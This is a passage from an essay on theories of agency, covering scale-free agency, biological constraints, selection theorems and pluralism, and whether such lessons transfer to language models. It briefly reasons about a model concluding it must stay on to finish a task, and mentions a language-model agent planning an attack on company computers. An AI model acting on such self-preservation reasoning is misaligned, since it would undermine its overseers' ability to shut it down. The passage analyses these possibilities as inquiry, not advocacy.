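In biology, general constraints can lead to precise predictions. Biologists measured how the volume of each component of a bacterium changes with the size of the cell. They extrapolated that a cell of about 10⁻²¹ cubic metres would be nothing but DNA, and one of about 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres would be nothing but ribosomes, which make its proteins. Real bacteria fall only a little outside this range, and the largest do so by filling about 98 per cent of their volume with storage. Biologists made these predictions by combining general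 constraints with many measurements of real cells, but researchers have few comparable measurements of agents.

In a discussion of his proposals, Wentworth sets a reasonable minimum standard, which is to say in what sense *E. coli* approximately maximises expected utility and a rock does not. The world-model theorem meets a similar standard, because it does not apply to a rock, which fails at almost every goal, or to a robot that pursues only immediate goals.

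### One theory for every scale

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed looking for a theory of agency that applies at every scale, from the parts of a mind to groups. Under such a theory, Ann, Ben, their shop and a chain of such shops would all be agents in the same sense. The theory would be useful for understanding the July message board, where goals seemed to belong sometimes to one copy and sometimes to hundreds.

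Expected utility theory does not work this way without further assumptions. Ann and Ben each have complete preferences, but their shop does not. We could make its preferences complete by adding up their scores, which gives 15 for North, 15 for South and 13 for East. But then Ann could exaggerate how much she likes North to get the shop moved there. A theory that applies at every scale needs a rule for combining agents that either prevents such lies or still works when they happen.

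Ngo's proposal does not yet justify extending conclusions from people to language models, because it assumes that some pattern repeats at every scale. Two owners with separate brains may combine differently from two copies of a model with the same weights. The proposal would need a theorem that covers people, copies and groups, as Gandy's theorem covered clerks and machines.

### Why the agents we know are a biased sample

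All known living things descend from a common ancestor. *E. coli* and people still build their cells from the same kinds of molecules and use almost the same genetic code. So if a thousand species share a feature, it may be essential to agency, or they may share it only because they inherited it from the same ancestor.

Three kinds of constraint help explain which agents exist. An agent must be a distinct thing that lasts, natural selection favours some of these things over others, and reason limits how an agent can sensibly choose. To find out which lessons from animals apply to a learned system, we can ask whether training imposes the same constraints.

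To be a distinct thing, an organism must be partly isolated from its surroundings. It cannot be completely isolated because it needs food and information from outside. A cell's membrane maintains this partial isolation. Training does not require a language model to maintain a similar boundary. The model's weights last because a company stores them, and a model that did nothing to preserve itself would normally score just as well in training. Deployment can impose a weak version of the constraint, as it did when the July agents began to sign their messages.

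Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and reproduce at different rates partly because of those traits. Gradient descent usually adjusts one set of weights, which has no offspring. Running many copies of the weights does not create such a population either, because the copies are identical. A looser kind of selection acts on whole models, since developers build on those that sell and drop the others. But this favours whatever customers and developers like, which could include being easy to switch off.

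The constraints of reason apply to anything that chooses, whatever it is made of. A program with circular preferences can become a money pump, losing money through a series of trades it willingly accepts, just as a person can. Training imposes such constraints only where breaking them lowers the score. Reinforcement learning on long tasks penalizes bad predictions about what an action will do, so we should expect it to produce models that predict well. But few training tasks include a series of trades that would exploit inconsistent preferences, so we have less reason to expect training to remove the inconsistencies.

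In the history of life, things that persisted came first, natural selection acted on them, and reasoning appeared much later. Training can produce a system that plans well but has never had to keep itself alive. A theory based on animals would lead us to expect planning and self-preservation to occur together. Self-preservation could still arise through reasoning, because a system may work out that it cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off. But it would then have a reason to stay on only while it had a task to finish, whereas an animal's fear of death does not depend on what it plans to do.

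This approach comes closest to what Gandy did. It separates reasons that depend on being an animal from those that do not, and would keep only conclusions that rest on the second kind. It is still much less exact than Gandy's principles. For example, nobody has drawn a clear line between reasoning and simpler kinds of learning, and it takes experiments to find out which constraints a particular training method enforces.

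### Doing without a single concept of agency

In a discussion of Wentworth's programme, Charlie Steiner asked why he should not sometimes describe people as having definite beliefs and sometimes as having probabilities, depending on what he needed. On this pluralist view, different concepts of an agent suit different questions, and none of them has to be the right one.

Wentworth replied that we cannot choose a description freely, because the system may not fit it. His example was a forecast reduced to a single best guess. Suppose a bus arrives either on time or twenty minutes late, with equal probability. The average delay is ten minutes, and anyone who plans around that will be wrong every day. This objection rules out descriptions that don't fit the system, but more than one accurate description may remain, just as a timetable and a maintenance record can both accurately describe the same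 bus.

DragonGod, who reviewed *Selection Theorems*, doubted that "agent" was the right concept for the systems that matter most. Base language models are powerful but do not fit the usual idea of an agent, and calling a pocket calculator an agent does not help us predict what it will do. DragonGod proposed theorems about anything that an optimisation process produces, including brains, trained networks and a sorting algorithm written by a person. Such theorems would cover language models whether or not they count as agents. But such a broad class makes the objection about weak predictions even harder to answer.

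Pluralism suits the existing definitions fairly well, since theorists devised them for different purposes. The idea of a self-maintaining individual helps determine whether failure can harm a system, while the world-model theorem helps determine what a system must know to carry out long tasks. Someone could mistakenly use the answer to one question as the answer to the other. A language-model agent might have no needs and still plan a successful attack on a company's computers, so denying that it is really an agent would not reduce the threat to the company.

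A pluralist also needs a new argument for each concept when the exemplar changes. Nayebi's theorem gives a reason to expect memory in any system that makes certain predictions well, including a language-model agent. The theorem doesn't support attributing hunger, fear or a wish to survive to a language model, so those attributions need separate arguments.
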